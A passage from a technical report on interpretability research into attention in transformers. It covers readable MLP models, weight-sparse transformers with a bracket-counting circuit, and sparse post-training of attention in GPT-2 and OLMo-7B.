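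The rule for calling a channel constant may also hide functions we would expect in early layers. A channel that is 1 at a share $p$ of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so any clean detector active at fewer than about 0.3% of tokens counts as constant. Most tokens, including "iens", are rarer than that, so even a perfect detector for one of them would count as constant. This can't easily explain why the share of constant channels rose when Oskin changed the MLPs, since the rule stayed the same. But it does mean that a constant channel may still be used. When Oskin traced how one readable model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", some layer 0 heads still attended to words such as "of" and "to" and promoted commas and function words.

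The table compares two of the readable models with an ordinary one. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

| Model | LAMBADA, one pass over the training text | LAMBADA, two passes | BLiMP, one pass | BLiMP, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4% | 27.5% | 80.7% | 82.3% |
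| Readable, a quarter of MLP units logical | 24.7% | 26.4% | 80.6% | 80.9% |
| Readable, half of MLP units logical | 26.1% | 26.2% | 79.8% | 79.3% |

The models performed similarly after one training pass, but the ordinary model did better on both tests after two. Oskin still considers them equal because each result comes from a single seed. The results would fit equally well if the other model had a small disadvantage that grows with training.

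### Models in which most weights are zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each component has few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

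One circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two has an early head whose attention is completely diffuse but simple to explain. One value channel of this head, which is in layer 2, detects opening brackets. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are nearly the same at every token, so it averages this channel evenly over all the tokens so far. A head in layer 4 then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

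The explanation predicts that the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. One opening bracket in 5 tokens gives an average of 0.2 and two give 0.4, but two in 20 tokens give only 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails on long lists in this way. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

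This head computes a broad average, and it is easy to understand once one knows what it averages, though one could learn almost nothing from its attention pattern alone. But even in this sparse model, the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

Gao and colleagues also gave the models a separate table, which an ordinary transformer lacks, that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based on the current one. This meant the sparse weights did not have to memorise common word pairs. Like Oskin's readable MLPs, the table handles some simple local work. They also made the heads unusually small, with 16 dimensions each, because this seemed to give each head fewer unrelated functions.

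Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the method's main limitations. Most of the nonzero weights also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each of a sample of weights matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. They tested only MLP weights, so these figures are not direct evidence about attention.

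### Making attention sparse after training

A cheaper method starts from a finished model and removes connections between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* gives every attention weight a gate that is either open or closed:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad g_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The chance that a gate is open depends on how well the query matches the key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a chosen target.

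GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The team trained it on passages of 64 tokens, so this leaves between 5 and 9 connections per head in a whole passage. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The team needed 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original to account for 90% of the model's behaviour when it copied a letter from a repeated sequence.

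The six averaging heads in layer 0 of the original GPT-2 small can't work as they did with so few connections. GPT-2 can evidently predict short passages almost as well without heads that spread their attention over dozens of tokens. But this doesn't show the heads' averages were useless in the original model. The extra training updated all the weights over 1.2 million steps, long enough for the model to develop another way to get the same information, and a record of recent words should be more useful in passages longer than 64 tokens.

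The clearest result about early attention comes from a toy model with four layers and one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. Without a penalty on connections, the model spread information about every digit over all positions. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attended in layer 0 to the digits that had to be added, and in layer 1 to a carried digit if there was one. The task therefore didn't require diffuse early attention, but ordinary training didn't penalize it.

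In the original GPT-2, the first token of the text is an attention sink in every layer after the first few. In the sparse version, attention to that token occurred mainly in layers 0 to 2 and disappeared almost completely from layer 5 onwards. A head that can close all its gates no longer needs a sink, so the early heads that still attend to the first token may be using it for something else, perhaps as a marker of position.

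### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

If a readable model performs as well as an ordinary one, then a readable solution exists, but the ordinary model may not use it. Similarly, the gated attention block could match a toy model's outputs without computing them in the same way. In Oskin's case one can't make the comparison, because the definition of a selective channel doesn't apply to values without upper or lower limits, such as those of an ordinary head.

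On two tasks, the sparse version of GPT-2 shared 40–50% of its most important heads with the original. But only 5–10% of the connections that remained in a sparse head matched the strongest connections of the corresponding original head, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. The researchers conclude that the extra training reorganised the computation instead of just removing what was unimportant. Most of the sparse attention patterns are therefore not simplified versions of the original ones.

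Gao and colleagues have better evidence that some mechanisms carry over from sparse models to ordinary ones. They used a sparse circuit to make the surprising prediction that ordinary models of similar ability would also fail on long nested lists, and those models did fail. The ordinary models may also track brackets with an average over the text, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

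They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments changed the input to a final attention or MLP layer. A similar test on the inputs to an averaging head at the bottom of the model could show whether an ordinary early head reads the same information as its sparse counterpart.
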